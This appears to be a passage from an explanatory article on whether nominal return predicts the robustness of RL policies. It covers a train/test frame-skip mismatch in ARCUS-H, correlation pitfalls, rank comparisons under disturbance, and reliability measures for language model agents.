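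The Pong results in the first release had a more basic problem, which the forum reviewer found in the code. The agent was trained with a frame skip of 4, meaning the game repeated each chosen action for four frames, but it was tested with a frame skip of 1. The agent receives the last four images together, which lets it tell where the ball is heading. The first and last of these images are 12 frames apart with a skip of 4 but only three frames apart with a skip of 1, so in the test the ball seems to move at a quarter of its usual speed. The policy also acts four times as often. It therefore faced an unfamiliar task even in the "undisturbed" phase, which sets the threshold.

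Zinebi chose the setting to get a finer measurement at each step, but agreed in the forum discussion of *ARCUS-H* that it changed the task and promised to match the settings in the next version. According to the April announcement, Pong and Space Invaders used the same preprocessing, but this does not rule out a mismatch between training and testing.

### What a weak correlation can hide

The correlation of 0.24 pools 12 tasks, but most people who compare policies have one task in mind. Pooling can hide a strong relationship within each task. For example, two agents on an easy task might have normalised returns of 0.5 and 0.7 and stability scores of 0.6 and 0.8, while two others on a harder task have returns of 0.7 and 0.9 and stability scores of 0.4 and 0.6. On both tasks, the agent with the higher return is also more stable, yet the correlation across all four agents is zero. Pooling can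 also produce a correlation that reflects only differences between tasks. The second release has about four algorithms per environment, so separate correlations for each task would be very imprecise.

Average return also can't predict which policies will hold up better under stress when they all have nearly the same return. NVIDIA's *How to Evaluate General-Purpose Robot Policies for Real-World Deployment* describes this problem for robot benchmarks, where scores become uninformative once every system succeeds more than 90% of the time. If ten CartPole agents all earn 500, you can't tell from their returns which would still balance the pole with a weak motor.

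Measurement error weakens a correlation further. If $q_x$ and $q_y$ are the shares of the variation in two measurements that reflect real differences, the observed correlation is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{q_x\, q_y}.$$

If the true correlation were 0.5, and 90% of the variance in one measure and 50% in the other reflected real differences rather than noise, the observed correlation would be only about 0.34. NVIDIA calculates that a success rate of 90% over 70 attempts has a 95% confidence interval of 80.5% to 95.9%. Over the 40 episodes of a single phase, the interval would be about 76% to 97%. Averaging over ten seeds reduces this error a lot, so chance variation between episodes probably isn't the main reason for the low correlation in the second release.

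A more important problem is that the composite score may penalise a policy for adapting well. A policy that responds to a weak motor by pushing harder may keep its full return, but its actions will differ from those in the undisturbed phase. If a channel penalises that difference, the policy scores lower on stability. Nominal return could therefore be a poor predictor of the composite score and still be a good predictor of return under disturbance, which is usually what an engineer wants to know.

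There is also a bias in the other direction. Permuting the actions ruins a skilled policy but has no effect on one that picks every action with equal probability, because the executed actions are as random as before. Any study that includes badly trained policies will therefore tend to find that some of the worst agents are the most stable, whether or not this holds for agents that someone might deploy.

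### Comparing rankings directly

A simpler check is to rank policies by return within one task, first without and then with a disturbance, and compare the rankings. The attack tests by Nie and colleagues provide the returns to do this for four training methods on four simulated robots. A rank correlation of 1 means the order stayed the same, and −1 means it reversed. The correlation is 0.8 on both Ant and HalfCheetah and 0.2 on both Walker2d and Hopper, an average of 0.5.

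But these figures include the method that Nie and colleagues designed, which ranked first throughout. Without it, the order of the other three reverses on Walker2d and Hopper, and the average rank correlation drops to −0.25. These comparisons cover too few methods to establish how well return predicts robustness in general, but they show that the answer can depend heavily on which methods are included, particularly when some were designed to resist the disturbance.

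Among three ordinary agents (DQN, PPO and IMPALA), the one with the highest score in the original Atari game also scored highest in the altered version for Freeway, Frostbite and Space Invaders, but not for Kangaroo, Pong, Breakout or Ms. Pac-Man. Three games out of seven is hardly better than chance, which would give two or three. In Kangaroo, all three agents scored almost nothing after the change, so their order there means little. These results cover only a few games and agents, but they are based on direct measurements of return, and they agree with the second release of *ARCUS-H* that a high nominal score is a weak reason to expect robustness.

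Researchers have found a similar pattern in language model agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Narayanan, 2026) uses twelve metrics to measure consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, recent gains in capability brought only small gains in reliability. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a leaderboard covering the same four dimensions, reports that accuracy climbed steadily over 24 months of model development while overall reliability improved little. Reliability rose moderately in highly structured environments and barely in open-ended tasks.

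Part of this gap appears without any disturbance. The leaderboard compares the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds with the chance that all of them do. A model that solves every task with probability 0.8 has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts, but only a 33% chance of succeeding every time. A model with the same accuracy that always solves the same 80% of tasks and never the others gets 80% on both measures. Since the reliability score combines this kind of consistency with resistance to disturbance, its slow growth doesn't show how well accuracy predicts resistance to disturbance alone.

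Any combined score of this sort depends on how much each part counts. *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* (Understanding Robots) reports that OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Astra briefly had the highest average on RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated robot tasks, ahead of models built for robots. It did very well on tasks that call for general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles into the largest possible number, but struggled with precise movements. With a couple more precision tasks in the average, another model might have come first. *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms* (Vinitsky, 2026) argues that the field has no agreed way to rank algorithms from benchmark results, and that this is why PPO is still so heavily used after a decade.

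Stress tests make policies harder to rank, because the order can differ from one disturbance to another. An engineer with a particular robot can avoid much of this difficulty by comparing the candidate policies' returns under the faults that robot is likely to have.
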